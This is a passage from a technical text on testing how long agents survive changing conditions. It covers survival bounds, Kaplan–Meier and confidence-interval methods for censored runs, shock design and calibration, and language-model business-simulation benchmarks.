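The simulated averages are usually closer to the lower bound, but they exceed it because the last step carries the solution past the limit. In two dimensions, an average of 43.6 changes means the squared distance at failure averaged 1.12 instead of 1. The upper bound is loose in two dimensions because the optimum can leave the tolerated area and return within the same block, which the calculation doesn't count as a failure.

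As the number of dimensions grows, expected survival falls towards 1, the minimum. In 200 dimensions, even a solution that starts at the optimum has less than a one in a million chance of surviving the first change. This happens because each dimension in the model adds movement while the tolerance stays fixed. In 100 dimensions, a typical step is as long as the tolerance. If the same total movement were spread over more dimensions, dσ² and the lower bound would stay the same. A user with many settings should therefore estimate the total size of a typical change before concluding that no solution can last.

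A user can tell from the bounds when more searching is pointless. Suppose a solution has to last ten changes on average. With 50 dimensions and a σ of 0.1, the upper bound is 3.1 even for a perfect start, so no optimiser can meet the requirement. With ten dimensions, Novoa-Hernández's search program got so close to the optimum that the lower bound was 9.999. The simulated average was above ten, but the bound was slightly too low to guarantee it. When the bound is this close to the requirement, errors in σ can easily change the conclusion. When Novoa-Hernández added errors to the estimate of σ, only 33 to 63 percent of the decisions in this ten-dimensional case stayed the same, compared with all of them in two dimensions.

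All these figures are averages, and a single solution can fail much earlier or later. In another experiment, with ten dimensions and 200 changes, 510 solutions stopped being acceptable, and only about 53 percent of them had survival times between the two bounds.

In the same experiment, re-optimising after every change required 200 replacements, while waiting for each solution to fail required 17.8 on average. These counts leave out the quality lost by waiting. Quality is minus the squared distance, so an acceptable solution is never more than 1 below the optimum, and waiting can lose at most 200 over the whole run. Waiting avoids about 182 replacements, so it is certain to be better overall if each replacement reduces quality by more than about 1.1.

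### When to place a solution ahead of the optimum

In Novoa-Hernández's model, the solution that is best now also has the longest expected survival, so giving up some quality today never extends it. For example, in one dimension with a tolerance of 1 and a σ of 0.5, a solution at the optimum has a 95 percent chance of surviving the next change. A solution placed 0.5 to the right has an 84 percent chance, because the extra room on one side adds less to its chance of survival than the lost room on the other side takes away. Novoa-Hernández proves that the current optimum has the best chance of survival over any number of changes and in any number of dimensions.

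Simulations on the moving peaks benchmark support the same conclusion. *A Simple Yet Effective Approach to Robust Optimization Over Time* compared a method that picks the current best solution with one that picks a solution whose neighbours are also good. The second method had the longer survival time on only one benchmark. Earlier papers had often left out the first method as a baseline, so readers couldn't tell whether a more elaborate search for robustness did any better.

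The result doesn't hold when the optimum drifts steadily. Suppose the optimum moves 0.3 to the right at every change, in one dimension, and the tolerance is 1. A solution placed at the optimum is 0.9 away after three changes and 1.2 away after four, so it fails at change 4. A solution placed 0.9 to the right of the optimum is worse at first, but the optimum reaches it at change 3, and it doesn't fail until change 7.

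| Change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance if placed at the optimum | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | **1.2** | | | |
| Distance if placed 0.9 ahead | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | **1.2** |

From change 0 to change 3, the two solutions are at the same distances from the optimum, but in opposite order. Their average quality over that window is therefore identical, and they differ only in survival time. However, placing a solution ahead of the optimum relies on predicting the direction of drift correctly. If the optimum moves left instead, that solution fails at the first change, while the one that started at the optimum still lasts until the fourth.

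A landscape with several peaks can also create a trade-off between a solution's current quality and how long it stays acceptable. Yazdani and colleagues describe methods that track each peak and record how much the quality of its best solution drops or rises after a change. Suppose the threshold for an acceptable solution is 40. Peak A is worth 60 now but typically changes by 25, while peak B is worth 50 and typically changes by 5. If each fell by its typical amount, A would be worth 35 and B would be worth 45, so the method chooses B.

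These methods search for quality first and estimate robustness afterwards. Searching directly for the longest predicted survival is harder, because survival time is a whole number and large areas of the landscape share the same value. Within such an area, a small step doesn't show the program which direction to search. Yazdani and colleagues report that particle swarm optimisation, a widely used search method, found no promising region in a ten-dimensional problem of this kind.

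### Mapping survival by starting condition

In Novoa-Hernández's model, the only thing that matters about the starting point is its distance from the optimum. In many systems, it also matters which critical quantity is high or low, so a test from one starting point is weak evidence about the others. McShaffrey and Beer use simple models of living cells to map the outcome for every starting point.

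McShaffrey and Beer's first cell contains two kinds of molecule, each of which speeds up the production of the other from a constant supply of food. Both decay. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1 or if their total exceeds 20, which makes it burst. McShaffrey and Beer simulated a million combinations of starting concentrations between 0 and 20 and mapped the outcome of each. About half started with a total above 20. The others formed one region of survival and three regions of death, one for each limit.

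The surviving cells settle at concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7. Some of the cells that die are moving toward the same concentrations. For example, a cell that starts with 9 of each molecule has a total of 18, which is within the limit. The first concentration then rises faster than the second falls, so the total passes the limit and the cell bursts after about seven time units. An analysis based only on where the equations settle would count this cell as a survivor.

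McShaffrey and Beer also calculate the borders between these regions. At one point on the line where the total is 20, a cell just touches the limit and turns back. Running the equations backwards from that point traces the border between cells that survive and cells that burst. Running them backwards from the corner where both concentrations are 0.1 traces the border between cells that run out of the first molecule and cells that run out of the second.

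Calculating the borders between outcomes can reveal regions that simulation misses. In McShaffrey and Beer's second model, the cell moves between two food sources. They simulated a million starting points at each of nine positions but missed two thin regions of death next to the region of survival. They found these regions when they calculated the borders. An evaluator who relies on sampling should therefore sample more densely near the viability limits and near any border between outcomes.

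A third model has two cells that affect each other. The first cell dies on its own at any starting concentration, but the second can survive alone, and both can survive together. If an agent relies on others, its survival time therefore depends partly on the group it is tested with.

This method needs exact equations that stay the same during the run, so it doesn't cover unannounced changes. An evaluator could draw one map for the conditions before a change and another for those after it, then look for starting points that switch from survival to death. With enough random disturbances, every cell eventually dies, so the map has to show expected lifetimes instead. McShaffrey and Beer cite early work in which moderate noise blurred the map's sharp borders into bands. The number of combinations of living and dead cells also doubles with each added cell, from 4 for two cells to 1,024 for ten.

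### Estimating survival from runs that end early

For most agents nobody has the equations, so evaluators must estimate survival from a limited number of runs. Some runs end before the agent fails, either because they reach the planned horizon or because a fault stops them. For these censored runs, the evaluator knows only that the agent survived at least that long.

Luo (2026), in *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU*, ran a simulated society of five language-model agents, each with health scores that could lead to its death. Two runs reached the target of 52 weeks. A third stopped after 50 weeks because the text the model had to read exceeded its limit. No agent died, so all three runs are censored as measurements of the agents' survival. But for an evaluator who wants to know how long the whole system can operate, the third run failed at week 51. The evaluator therefore has to decide beforehand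 which endings count as failures.

Luo also attempted two runs with the health module switched off. A slowdown after a restart ended one at week 21, and a storage fault ended the other at week 38. These runs can't be used even as censored data on deaths from poor health, because switching off the module removed the rule that makes agents die.

The standard way to include censored runs is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each failure, the evaluator counts the runs still under observation and calculates what fraction of them got past that moment. Multiplying these fractions gives the estimated chance of surviving to time t:

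S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of runs under observation just before the i-th failure time and dᵢ is the number that failed then.

Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs with a horizon of 60 months. Three agents fail, at months 10, 20 and 40. A server fault ends another run at month 15, and the remaining six reach month 60.

| Month | Runs under observation | Failures | Fraction surviving | Estimated survival |
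|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 78.75% |
| 40 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 67.5% |

The lost run is included in the ten runs counted at month 10 but not in the count at month 20. Estimated survival to month 60 is 67.5 percent. Counting the lost run as a failure would give 60 percent. Leaving it out would give 66.7 percent but would discard the 15 months it survived.

The estimate assumes that the runs lost to faults were no more likely to fail than the others. This is usually true of runs lost to a power cut, but it may not be true when a server crashes because the agent has flooded it with requests, since that agent could already have been close to failing. The evaluator can check how much this matters by calculating survival for the two extreme cases. Survival would be 60 percent if the lost agent had gone on to fail, and 70 percent if it had reached month 60.

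The area under the survival curve up to the horizon is the restricted mean survival time, the average time survived within the test. Here it is

10 × 1 + 10 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.7875 + 20 × 0.675 = 48.25 months.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, use both measures on 84,540 runs of a task in which language-model agents must wait 20 steps before taking a reward. They count taking it early as failure and find a restricted mean of 16.47 steps. They also model the hazard, the chance that an agent fails at a given step if it has lasted until then. The hazard can distinguish an agent that usually fails at once or not at all from one that wears down gradually, even if both reach the end equally often.

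None of these estimates extends beyond the horizon. In the ten-run example, the curve never falls to 50 percent, so the evaluator can say only that the median survival time is probably more than 60 months.

### Confidence limits and shared shocks

Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) puts 95 percent confidence intervals around its survival curves with Greenwood's formula, which estimates the variance as

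S(t)² · Σ dᵢ/(nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)).

For the ten runs, this gives a standard error of 15.5 percentage points and an interval from about 37 to 98 percent. The difference between 67.5 and 60 percent is small by comparison, but with hundreds of runs, how we treat the lost ones could easily affect the estimate more than chance does.

If all 20 runs in a test reach the horizon, the textbook confidence interval for the failure rate, which relies on the central limit theorem, is 0 percent plus or minus 0. This implies that the agent can't fail, which 20 runs are too few to prove. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this interval for small tests and recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead.

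An exact limit is easy to calculate in this case. If the agent fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. The evaluator looks for the p at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

If an agent completes 20 runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Getting that upper limit below 5 percent takes 59 runs without a failure, and getting it below 1 percent takes 299.

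When some runs fail and none is censored, the evaluator can choose between several confidence intervals. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often they contain the true value. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval did so at least 95 percent of the time in almost every case, but was somewhat wider. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95 percent, but fell to 89 percent for 11 observations and a true rate of 95 percent. Survival tests often have similarly few runs and few failures, so the exact interval is the safer choice for them.

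All these limits assume that the runs fail independently, and shared shocks break that assumption. Suppose one five-year period in ten contains a crash that ruins every agent of a certain type, and nothing else harms them. The chance that 20 agents all survive is 12 percent if each goes through a different period, but 90 percent if they all go through the same one. In the second case, 20 survivors are hardly better evidence than one, and the formula above with a single run gives an upper limit of 95 percent instead of 14 percent.

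Running five agents through each of four market histories is an intermediate case. If no agent fails, the evaluator can treat each history as one observation, which gives an upper limit of about 53 percent for the share of histories in which any of the five would fail. The evaluator therefore learns more about shared shocks by adding a fifth history than by adding twenty more agents to the first four. Repeated tests of one trained agent are also linked, because they all depend on the same training run. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that the standard correction for such clustered data also gives unreliable intervals when there are few observations.

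## Designing and delivering the changes

An evaluator who needs another market history for a survival test can wait for new market data or invent a history. Inventing one means deciding what changes, how quickly and by how much. Poor choices can produce a test that every agent passes or every agent fails.

### What changes, how fast and how severely

A shock is a change that the evaluator imposes during a test. It can affect the agent's resources, the environment's dynamics, the agent's rivals or the viability limits.

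| What changes | Example for the coffee trader | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Half the usual coffee comes to market | A trader with a full warehouse may not notice for weeks |
| Dynamics | Payment for a sale takes five days instead of one | Slow traders may be unaffected |
| Rivals | A faster trader enters the market | The result depends on the rival too |
| Limits | The minimum balance rises from $2,000 to $3,000 | A trader holding $2,500 fails at once, whatever it does |

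SAIL-ON, a programme of the US research agency DARPA on agents that meet unfamiliar situations, uses a finer list. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives its eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. An evaluator can use such a list to check that a test doesn't consist of ten versions of the same change. Designing changes separately from scenarios, as *NovPhy* (2023) does for physics puzzles, also helps, because each change can then appear in several scenarios. If a trader copes with a higher fee in one market but not in four others, its success probably had more to do with that market than with the fee.

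Whether a change is fast or slow depends on how quickly the agent can adapt. Bulitko and Bulitko (2020), in *Complexity of Agents in Non-stationary Environments*, evolved a population of arithmetic formulas to match a target number that rose in steps from 0 to 3. When each step lasted at least 100 time units, the population matched every target. It also did so when the target changed ten times faster. At a hundred times the original speed, it missed the last target, and its best formula gave 2.78 instead of 3. These were single runs, so they give only a rough idea of the speed at which the population fails to keep up.

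The severity of a change is hard to judge from its description. In SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests, an independent team changed the game partway through a series of 100 games and kept the change for the rest. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that one agent won 76.5 percent of its games without a change. In one category of changes, it won 71.1 percent under changes labelled easy, 64.9 percent under medium and 28.9 percent under hard. In another category, it won 75.0, 78.1 and 81.6 percent respectively, so the "hard" changes seem to have made the game slightly easier for it. Evaluators should therefore measure severity by testing each change on pilot agents.

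A shock must also leave some way of surviving, because a test that pushes every agent out of the viability kernel can't show which agent would have found one. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a benchmark whose environment changes silently between tasks, checks this by replaying reference solutions from start to finish with all the changes in place. It also tests whether an agent can discover each change through its tools and correct its course within its budget. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) limits its hidden changes to plausible ones that moderately shift the best actions. Each change replaces one of the factors that matter and reverses the effect of another.

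### Notice, learning and resets

Whether the agent receives notice and whether it may keep learning are separate choices, and testing all four combinations helps to locate a weakness. These are invented survival rates for one trader under the same tariff:

| | Frozen | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden change | 40% | 55% |
| Announced change | 70% | 75% |

Telling the trader about the tariff raises its survival by 30 points even when it can't learn, so its main problem is detecting the tariff. If its developers had only the result from the test without learning or notice, they might spend a year improving its trading rules instead of its ability to detect tariffs.

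*Robust Optimization through Neuroevolution* (Pagliuca and Nolfi, 2018) distinguishes robustness, which means working well in new conditions immediately, from the ability to adapt to them. Only robustness helps when conditions change too fast, when nobody can monitor them closely enough or when adapting takes too many resources. A frozen evaluation measures robustness. *NovelGym* (2024) measures both robustness and adaptation. It trains an agent without changes, introduces a change, records the immediate effect, lets the agent adapt and tests it again.

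Resets between shocks hide accumulated damage. A trader that starts with $10,000 and loses $4,500 to each of two shocks falls below its limit of $2,000 only if the evaluator doesn't restore its balance in between. The evaluator also has to decide whether a reset clears the agent's memory. A trader that keeps its notes through several resets can learn that the tariff always arrives on day 51, so the shock is no longer hidden. Clearing the notes or varying the date prevents this.

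### Shocks that somebody has written

The main difficulty, described in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), is that a problem is no longer new once developers have tested and debugged an agent on it. Part of the solution then comes from the developers' experience instead of the agent's abilities. The paper proposes generating an artificial world that developers can't inspect until after the test, but leaves the implementation to future work. Existing tests only partly overcome this difficulty.

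One option is to keep the changes secret until developers have submitted their agents. In SAIL-ON, one group created the changes and another built the agents. In *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), outside evaluators tested an agent on more than 60 changes to Monopoly that its developers hadn't seen, and the evaluators knew nothing about how the agent worked. This stopped the developers from preparing for particular changes and the evaluators from choosing changes to suit the agent. But the developers did know that the game would be Monopoly.

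Keeping the shocks secret also becomes less effective the more often they are reused. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving any given shock. The chance that at least one version survives eight or more of ten shocks is about two in three. An evaluator can limit the number of submissions or keep a fresh set of shocks for the final result.

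People who design changes to an environment tend to think of similar ones. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) presents a tool that proposes changes to a human expert, partly to reduce this bias. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) presents AGNI, a system in which a language model writes the changes. AGNI breaks assumptions behind successful attempts at a computer task but keeps the task solvable. Agents performed substantially worse on the altered tasks, and skill on the original tasks didn't reliably predict how well an agent adapted. Training on altered tasks improved performance on new ones, so developers with access to the generator can prepare agents for the kinds of change it produces. A language model may also overlook the same possibilities as an agent built on it.

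The changes can be real events that happened after the agent's training data ended, which nobody designed for the test. The evaluator then has to make sure the agent can't look up what happened. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that messy real-world tasks can reveal shortcuts and unexpected behaviour that automated benchmarks can't, though it accepts that the results are noisier.

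Rivals that learn also create changes that nobody designed. But because they adapt to the agent they play, two agents under test soon face different rivals. An evaluator can make the comparison fair again by saving copies of the rivals at several stages and having every agent play every copy, but the saved copies no longer adapt.

None of these remedies lets an evaluator produce Knightian uncertainty on demand. Secret shocks from outsiders show whether an agent copes with changes its own developers didn't foresee, which is a useful but narrower result.

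### Neuroevolution Arena

*Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) reports a survival test in which the shock and the recovery target together were too demanding to distinguish between the agents. The simulation used a 100 by 100 grid in which each place was empty or held a cell with its own small neural network. A cell senses its neighbours and can reproduce or share energy. It dies when its energy runs out or its hunger reaches a limit.

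Ge and Cheng compared three training regimes. In EvoEvo, the networks change only through inheritance and mutation. In RLRL, they also learn from rewards during a cell's life. EvoRL combines the two, with the first layer evolving and the later layers learning. They crossed these regimes with two architectures, MLP4 with about 12,500 weights and Wide128 with about 41,300. They trained each of the six resulting conditions three times for 50,000 generations and saved one controller from each run. They tested the 18 controllers in 198 simulations, with all learning and mutation switched off.

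| Test | Simulations | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 135 | 600 cells of each condition, 5,000 steps | EvoEvo with MLP4 did best, winning 11 of 15 comparisons |
| All six | 9 | 200 cells of each condition, 5,000 steps | Five conditions won at least once |
| Survival | 54 | 1,200 cells of one condition, of which the shock removes 97 percent | No population recovered to 5,000 cells |

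EvoEvo won most pairs despite its poor score in training. With MLP4, its training fitness was about 150,000, against 335,000 for EvoRL and 299,000 for RLRL. The frozen test prevented EvoRL and RLRL from learning while they competed, so the comparison doesn't show that learning is useless in competition.

In the survival test, each population had 1,000 steps to recover and up to three attempts. Those that recovered would have gone on to shocks of 98 and 99 percent, but none recovered, so every condition scored zero. This is a floor effect, where a test is so hard that nobody passes. For literal survival, 50 of the 54 populations still had living cells at the end, which is close to a ceiling effect, where nearly everybody passes.

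### Could a population have reached 5,000?

The simulation charges each cell energy at every step, and the charge rises steeply with crowding. For a population p above 800, it is

c = 0.05 × [1 + ((p − 800)/130)²].

A newborn cell has 10 units of energy. If it gains nothing, it can pay for the following number of steps:

| Population | Charge per cell per step | Steps a newborn can pay for |
|---|---|---|
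| 800 | 0.05 | 200 |
| 1,200 | 0.52 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 2,634 | 10 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 52 | 0.2 |

The regular sources of energy are small by comparison. For example, a cell surrounded by eight similar neighbours gains 0.5 units a step. When the population exceeds roughly 2,600 cells, a newborn can hardly survive its first step without a large gift or a victory in combat. The average final populations of the six conditions ranged from 1,619 to 2,430, all below that level.

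Yet populations in training averaged between 4,905 and 6,008, so crowds of this size can exist. The fitness scores suggest that large energy reserves sustained them. A cell gets one point for each step it lives, ten for each offspring and one for every 200 units of energy. Average lifetimes were 29 to 67 steps, so scores of 150,000 or more must come almost entirely from energy, which would mean tens of millions of units per cell. A cell with that much energy could easily use 52 units a step. The researchers saved only the networks, so the test populations didn't inherit these reserves.

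The rules therefore allow 5,000 cells in principle, especially because they refund the crowding charge to species with three members or fewer. But the first shock left only 36 cells, which then had 1,000 steps to grow to more than four times the population before the shock. Very probably, no controller could have achieved that. A control run without a shock would have been a simple way to check whether the population could reach 5,000. The pair tests could also help to check this, because they started from the same total of 1,200 cells, ran for 5,000 steps and recorded the population every 50 steps. If those populations never reached 5,000 either, the target measured the effect of the crowding rule.

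Every condition would have recovered on average if the threshold for recovery had been a return to 1,200 cells. Ge and Cheng rightly decline to lower the threshold after seeing the results. EvoRL with MLP4 had the largest average final population, but it led in only two of the three sets of training runs.

### Calibrating the shock

Ge and Cheng recommend setting the threshold on separate pilot data and choosing several endpoints in advance. Their suggestions include the time to regain a fixed share of the earlier population, the area under the recovery curve, the probability of extinction and the diversity of the survivors. If one of these hits a floor or a ceiling, another may still distinguish the agents.

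Suppose an evaluator tests four shocks, each on 20 pilot populations. All 20 recover after losing 50 percent of their members, 16 after losing 80 percent, 9 after losing 90 percent and none after losing 97 percent. The main test should use losses of 80 and 90 percent. It shouldn't include the pilot agents, because the evaluator chose these shocks based on their results.

A shock that about half the agents survive needs far fewer runs. To distinguish two agents with survival chances p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs for each is roughly

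n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

If two agents have 60 and 40 percent chances of surviving a shock, each needs about 94 runs for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference and a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. If a harsher shock cuts their chances to 2 and 1 percent, each needs about 2,300 runs, although the first agent is now twice as likely to survive as the second.

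### Training runs are the independent evidence

The 198 simulations all reuse the same 18 controllers, so they are not 198 independent pieces of evidence about training regimes. If one EvoEvo run happened to produce an unusually good controller, that controller wins again in every test it enters. Ge and Cheng therefore treat each condition as having a sample size of three.

Suppose survival rates have a standard deviation of 10 points between training runs and 10 points between tests of the same controller. With n training runs and m tests of each, the variance of the average survival rate is 10²/n + 10²/(nm).

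| Design | Tests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 training runs, 3 tests each | 9 | 6.7 points |
| 3 training runs, 100 tests each | 300 | 5.8 points |
| 9 training runs, 1 test each | 9 | 4.7 points |

In the pair tests, only 4 of the 15 pairs of conditions had the same winner in all three sets of training runs. Coin tosses would agree this way for a quarter of the pairs, or 3.75 on average. The evidence for the apparent rankings, including the finding that the best regime depends on the architecture, is therefore weak.

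Two features of Ge and Cheng's design make the results harder to interpret. They matched controllers by run number, so the first controller from one condition met only the first from another. Testing all nine combinations would have taken 405 simulations instead of 135 and shown how much the results depended on the pairing. They also averaged over three settings, two that allowed cooperation and one that allowed attack, so the average gives cooperation twice the weight of attack. They recommend treating such settings as a separate, balanced factor.

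Evaluators of large language models usually can't retrain the model. They can learn a lot about that particular model from repeated tests, but very little about the method that produced it.

### How long to run and how much to vary

A test can also be too short to reveal failures. In *Biomaker CA*, Randazzo and Mordvintsev (2023) simulated plant-like organisms that grow, compete for nutrients and reproduce with mutations. They ran four kinds of organism 16 times each in an environment called "sideways". After 1,000 steps, none of the 64 populations had died out. In runs of 10,000 steps, 34 of 64 died out, ranging from 3 of 16 for the best kind to 13 of 16 for each of the two worst.

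Dying plants changed the amount and position of the earth without anyone imposing a shock. One population died out after roughly 38,000 steps, in a world that had become a giant heap of earth. More runs of 1,000 steps would only have made the evaluator more confident in a figure that didn't apply to longer periods.

Longer runs take more computation, however. In another environment, Randazzo and Mordvintsev improved their organisms over 30 rounds of 32 simulations, each of 1,000 steps, for a total of 960,000 steps. Runs ten times as long would have needed 9.6 million. They kept to 1,000 because late extinctions had appeared only in "sideways". A few long pilot runs can likewise show whether a short horizon would miss late extinctions.

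In *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (2017), Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi studied how much conditions should vary during training. They evolved controllers for a cart with two upright poles. A trial ended after 1,000 steps, or earlier if a pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart left its track, so the score was in effect an average survival time. They re-tested the evolved controllers on the same 1,000 random combinations of slope, friction and starting state.

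| Conditions during evolution | Best average score |
|---|---|
| The same set throughout | 659 |
| A new set every generation | 710 |
| A new set every 100 generations | 760 |

Each figure is for the settings that worked best with that schedule, and every schedule had 50 million trials. Intervals from 10 to 200 generations did about equally well. Milano and colleagues suggest that new conditions encourage change but must last long enough for useful mutations to become established. With a single condition that never changed, the best score was 95.

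The re-test used new combinations from the same ranges as the training, so it doesn't show how the controllers would handle a third pole or a broken sensor. It gave every controller the same conditions, which matters because the candidate with the highest score during evolution has typically met favourable ones, as Pagliuca and Nolfi point out. They recommend choosing the winner by re-testing in new conditions. To report how good the winner is, an evaluator needs another set of conditions, because the winner may have been lucky in the re-test too.

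### Changing the problem during a run

The controllers in those tests had stopped learning. In *DIAS*, Hodjat, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2022) tested a system that keeps adapting. DIAS is a population of simple programs that solve a problem collectively, and each program loses energy at a rate that depends on its contribution. The researchers first gave it one exclusive-or problem, in which the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then gave it two such problems at once, then three, and finally one again.

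DIAS solved the whole sequence in seven of ten runs. In one of those runs, it took 55,574 attempts to solve the first problem and 51 when that problem returned, so it had kept something useful. The comparison method evolved programs that each tried to solve the whole problem alone. This method solved the single problem quickly both times but never solved two or three after a switch.

The method's apparent failure to adapt may reflect the difficulty of the new problems, because it also had trouble when it started on them fresh. In those runs, it solved the double problem three times out of ten and the triple problem not at all. Its failure on the triple problem is therefore not evidence about adaptation, and the difference between three in ten and none in ten could easily be chance. Every test with a mid-run change needs a control in which an agent starts in the new conditions. Without one,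 an evaluator can't distinguish an agent that adapts badly from one that couldn't have solved the new problem anyway.

The timing of the switches also differed between runs, because each came as soon as the system had solved the current problem, or after 100,000 attempts. This schedule suits tests of whether a system can complete a sequence, but if all agents need to face the same history, the switches must come at fixed times.

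### Comparing scores when the test evolves

Agents improve, so even a well-calibrated test eventually becomes too easy. Replacing its tasks solves that problem but makes old and new scores hard to compare. In *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) started with 100 tasks in eight desktop applications, such as a web browser and a spreadsheet. Over four rounds, a language model rewrote each task to make it harder or cover more of the software's functions. It also rewrote the programs that check the results. The model used records of how three agents had performed to guide its changes to the tasks. Two other agents took the tests without influencing them.

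| Agent | Original tasks | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 53.6 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 78.0 | 61.7 | 44.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.0 | 61.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus (no influence) | 73.0 | 59.5 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (no influence) | 68.0 | 56.0 | 44.0 |

The agents stayed the same, so their scores fell because the test became harder. The drop from the original tasks to round 1 is hard to interpret because the scoring changed from all-or-nothing to partial credit at the same time. From round 1 to round 4, the three agents that guided the changes lost 13.4 points on average and the other two lost 12.7. This suggests that the later rounds weren't aimed at the three agents' particular weaknesses. But GPT-5.5 was not a fully independent check, since Wang and colleagues also used it to write the tasks and the checking programs.

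Wang and colleagues used the same software, 50-step limit and rules for accepting new tasks in every round to keep the rounds comparable, and they derived every new task from one of the original 100. People who reviewed 400 runs agreed with the checking programs in 84 percent of cases. By round 4, the average run took 39.3 steps. If tasks keep getting longer, the results may start to reflect the step limit instead of the agents' ability.

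Re-running old agents on the new test lets evaluators compare agents from different years. Suppose an old agent scored 54 in round 4 but scores only 48 on the round 5 tasks, where a new agent scores 56. The new agent is 8 points ahead on the same tasks, while comparing its score with the old agent's round 4 score would show a lead of only 2 points. Evaluators therefore need to keep old agents in working order or include the same secret set of tasks in every round.

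### A checklist and a rough budget

Here is a possible design for a test of two methods of training coffee traders.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | Traders from one method stay above $2,000 more often |
| Changes | Less coffee, slower payment, a new rival, and no change as a control |
| Author | An outside team, which reveals nothing until developers submit their agents |
| Notice and learning | No notice; each agent runs both frozen and learning |
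| Resets | World and memory between runs, nothing during a run |
| Severity | About half of separate pilot agents survive, and a reference policy survives every time |
| Endpoints, fixed in advance | Survival to day 500, lowest balance, days to regain the earlier balance |
| Horizon | 500 days, plus a few runs of 5,000 days |
| Independent units | Ten training runs per method |
| Comparability | The same five market histories for all; two old agents in every later edition |

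Suppose a training run costs $200 and a simulated run of 500 days costs $0.40.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 agents × $200 | $4,000 |
| Main test | 20 agents × 4 conditions × 5 histories × 2 modes = 800 runs | $320 |
| Pilot training | 4 agents × $200 | $800 |
| Pilot test | 4 agents × 3 changes × 4 severities × 5 histories × 2 modes = 480 runs | $192 |
| Long runs | 20 agents × 2 histories, at $4 each | $160 |
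| Total | | $5,472 |

Assuming the same spread as before (10 points between training runs and 10 between tests), the difference between the two methods under any one change has a standard error of about 4.9 points. The test can detect a gap of 15 points but would probably miss one of 5. Doubling the number of histories in the main test costs another $320 and lowers the standard error only to 4.7 points, though it covers a wider range of markets. Doubling the number of training runs costs $4,480 and lowers the standard error to 3.5 points.

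## Survival tests of language-model agents

In 2026, several research groups built tests in which a language-model agent runs a business through months or years of simulated time, and the run ends early if the business runs out of money. The model acts by calling functions, known as tools, to check the bank balance, change a price or order stock. When it ends the day or month, the simulator calculates sales, costs and deliveries. A run can involve thousands of calls and more text than the model can process at once, so the four main tests also give the agent a notebook to consult later.

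### Four simulated businesses

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces these tests back to Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a single vending machine over about 2,000 messages. Vending-Bench 2 extends the run to a full year and adds dishonest suppliers. Language models play the suppliers in both versions, so a result can depend on how a supplier happened to reply. YC-Bench (2026) removes that source of chance. Its agent runs a start-up for a year with clients who follow fixed rules, but has no suppliers to bargain with.

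*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in charge of a consumer lending company's finances. In its test, EnterpriseArena, the company starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. Each month, the agent can make up to 20 enquiries and then either closes the books, asks for new capital, or passes. Closing the books gives it accurate accounts but uses up the month. New capital arrives one to six months after a successful request, and the agent receives 70 to 100 percent of what it asked for.

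In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a supermarket with 96 products and five possible suppliers for each. The agent starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent. It sets prices, orders stock and decides which 40 products go on the shelves.

In E-Commerce Bench, the agent starts with ¥100,000 and can run up to four online shops at once. It bargains with suppliers, and 152 of the 576 are fraudulent. Customers' payments take nine days to clear after the agent ships an order, and the agent then has to transfer the money to the bank account used to pay bills.

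*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) places eight companies, each with $500,000 and its own agent, in one market where they compete for the same customers. Every seven days, the agents revise their prices, orders and budgets.

| Test | Horizon | A run fails when | Agents and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena (March 2026) | 132 months | Cash drops below zero | 11 models, five runs each |
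| RetailBench (June 2026) | 180 days | Funds are negative for ten days in a row | 7 models, best run of each |
| E-Commerce Bench (August 2026) | 365 days | The bank balance is negative for ten days in a row | 18 models, five runs each |
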